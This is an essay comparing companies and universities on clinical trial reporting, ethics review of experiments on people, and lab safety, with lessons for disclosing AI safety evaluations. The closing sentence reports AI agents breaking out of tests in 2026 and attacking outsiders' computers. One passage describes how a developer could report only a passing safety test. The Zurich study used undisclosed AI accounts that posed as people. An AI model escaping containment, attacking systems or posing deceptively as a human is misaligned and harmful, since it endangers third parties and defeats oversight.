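Companies have complied better with the legal requirement to report clinical trial results than universities or the US government have. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 40.9% of them, and for 63.8% when late reports are included. According to a University of Oxford (2020) summary, companies reported on time for 50% of their trials, universities and other non-industry sponsors for 34%, and the US government for 31%.

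After adjusting for differences such as trial type and the sponsor's experience, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting on time were 3.08 times those of a non-industry sponsor. If a university had a one in three chance of meeting the deadline for a given trial, a company would have about a 61% chance. An older audit, described in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines*, also found that companies did better, though they reported only 17% of their trials on time.

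*Impact of Enforcement of FDA Amendments Act of 2007*, by Long and Fox, extended the comparison to September 2022. Long and Fox work for a company that provides communications services to drug firms, but they used data from DeVito.

| Sponsor | Trials due | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5,889 | 49% | 73% |
| Universities and other non-industry sponsors | 7,441 | 36% | 73% |
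| NIH | 405 | 45% | 97% |
| Other US government | 179 | 21% | 52% |

Companies reported on time more often, but universities had eventually reported as large a share of their trials. Among trials that missed the deadline, non-industry sponsors later reported 58% and companies 47%, a pattern DeVito and colleagues had also noticed. It could mean that academics are often late because nobody is managing the paperwork, while late companies more often have something to hide. But a missing result does not prove concealment, because some companies will have closed down or abandoned the drug.

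Other evidence supports the point about paperwork. In DeVito and colleagues' study, sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66% of them on time, compared with 21% for sponsors with the fewest. That gap is wider than the one between companies and universities. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, observed that large companies have departments for dealing with regulators. When the 2017 rule was new, only 35% of the academic organisations in one survey had a policy on reporting results, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*. A university that neglects reporting may never have made anyone responsible for it.

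Universities and companies also differ in why they leave tr1ial results unreported. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), an article by a campaign group, says deliberate concealment is less of a problem in universities, where researchers get little credit for reporting a treatment that failed. In either case, the patients who took part in the trial and the doctors who need the results don't get them.

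The government has rarely enforced the law against either sector. TranspariMED counted eight warning letters and no fines, although Long and Fox estimate that the government could have imposed more than $45 billion in fines by March 2023. After the FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, the share of trials reported on time rose only from 40.7% to 42.3%. An investigation by the journal *Science*, described in Clinical Research News' *Missing Data On ClinicalTrials.gov Shows Failure Of Research Culture* (2020), found 30 companies, universities and medical centres that had never met a deadline.

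The FDA has recently become more active. In March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and estimated that 29.6% of the trials most likely to be covered had no results (FDA, 2026). In October it sent formal notices to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, over missing trial data (Russo, 2026). The journals' registration rule had worked within months because researchers who ignored it could not publish in those journals. A disclosure law for AI companies will probably need a similarly immediate consequence for those that ignore it.

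### What drug regulation has and AI lacks

Turner could find the missing trials because the FDA had a complete list. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to tell the agency about its trials in advance and hand over the results, including data from failed trials. No regulator has a complete list of the safety tests an AI company has run. State law requires developers to publish evaluations, but they can leave out any they abandoned or repeated.

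Suppose a model passes a safety test with 30% of the possible wordings of the questions. A company that tries ten wordings at random has a 97% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.7^10), and could truthfully report only that one. A reader who knew about all ten would trust the result much less. Developers could prevent this selective reporting by registering each planned evaluation before running it, as medical researchers do. The government testers in Amodei's plan would also need the company's own record of failed tests.

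A regulator with full access can also correct what companies tell the public. Since July 2025 the FDA has published more than 200 letters rejecting drugs, and analysts quoted in BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* said that companies can no longer easily misrepresent the FDA's reasons. But the FDA relies on less evidence than it used to. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, starting in 2017, the most common number of studies behind a new approval fell to one, and that companies sponsored a growing share of those studies.

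Drug companies can also be more open because patents protect their products, usually for 20 years from the application. A rival who reads the trial results still cannot copy the drug. An AI company's most valuable knowledge is often how it chose its data and trained its model. Competitors train their models in private, so a patent on a training method would be hard to enforce, and the company keeps the method secret instead.

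Drug companies had patents to protect them from competitors, but they still withheld trials that made their drugs look bad, so Congress had to require publication. The comparison with medicine therefore supports requiring AI companies to disclose safety results much more strongly than requiring them to disclose training methods. Disclosing a failed safety test may embarrass a company, but it seldom reveals how to build the model.

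### Experiments on people who did not know

Unlike most technology companies, universities have ethics review for experiments on people. The main American rule, the Common Rule, covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or pays for. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. It applies when researchers interact with living people or use private information that identifies them. A review board must normally approve the work, though many low-risk studies are exempt, and participants must usually give informed consent. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

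A company that shows two versions of its website to different users and compares their behaviour usually falls outside these rules. It has no federal grant, and it wants to improve a product, not to add to general knowledge. Many universities choose to review all their research on people, whoever funds it. A few states go further than federal law. Maryland, for instance, applies the federal standard to privately funded research too.

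Facebook's emotion experiment fell into this gap. For a week in January 2012, the company hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users, without telling them, to see whether their mood would change. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. A scientific journal published the results in June 2014, with two co-authors who had worked on the study at Cornell University, and many readers were furious. Cornell's review board had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal printed an expression of concern but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

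Researchers at the University of Zurich did go through ethics review, and their experiment was arguably worse. From November 2024 to March 2025 they used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posed as, among others, a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Another AI system guessed some users' age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts so that the comments could appeal to them personally. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not, and they told the moderators only after the experiment had finished.

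A faculty ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules. But its advice was not binding, since Swiss law requires binding approval mainly for health research. The researchers also began to personalise the arguments without consulting the committee again. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, and the team agreed not to publish.

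The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same subject without deceiving anyone. It took existing posts from the forum, had its models write replies, and asked human testers to judge the replies in private. A company had therefore designed a more careful study than a university team with an ethics committee. The Zurich team used deception to learn how people behave when they think they are talking to another person, which OpenAI's method could not show. That reason does not justify ignoring the committee's advice.

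Public anger also gives both sectors a reason to hide such work. People learned about the Facebook experiment only because the company published it, and a company that saw the reaction could decide to keep running experiments but stop publishing them. Facebook set up a review process later in 2014, but its own employees ran it. A rule that covered experiments because of their effects on people, whether or not anyone planned to publish, would remove this advantage of not publishing.

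### Accidents in chemistry laboratories

Universities have a reputation for being less careful than companies about laboratory safety. In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was transferring a liquid that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat, and died of her burns 18 days later. Prosecutors charged her supervisor, Patrick Harran, with breaking labour safety law, and eventually settled the case in return for community service and a payment to a burns centre.

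The philosopher Janet Stemwedel and an industrial chemist who blogs as Chemjobber discussed the case in Scientific American's *Why does lab safety look different to chemists in academia*. They noticed that chemists in industry tended to criticise the conditions in Harran's laboratory, while academics objected that it was like that everywhere. They suggested several reasons. Professors run their laboratories with great autonomy, and few colleagues know enough about their work to spot a danger. Universities promote them mainly for research. Students come and go, so there are fewer experienced people to stop a beginner's mistake. Chemjobber thought that Sangji's death would have ended careers at a very large company.

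These are informed opinions, and good figures are scarce. Safety specialists have often claimed that academic laboratories have many times more accidents than industrial ones, but in a 2020 review in *Nature Chemistry*, Dana Ménard and John Trant found that researchers knew little about how often academic accidents happen. The explanation is still plausible, partly because the same control rights let professors choose both their research questions and their safety precautions.

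The law differs too. American workplace safety rules protect employees, so they covered Sangji, who was on the payroll, but they often do not cover students doing the same work. A company's chemists are all employees, and the company expects inspections, insurance claims and lawsuits if they get hurt. Careful habits can still spread from one sector to the other. In 2012, Dow Chemical began working with several universities to improve safety in their laboratories.

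Chemical companies earned their good reputation for laboratory safety by protecting their own staff, for whom they are legally responsible. They have been much less reliable at protecting people outside the laboratory. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked a poisonous gas that killed thousands of people living nearby. The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026 also mostly put outsiders at risk, such as the owners of the computers they attacked.
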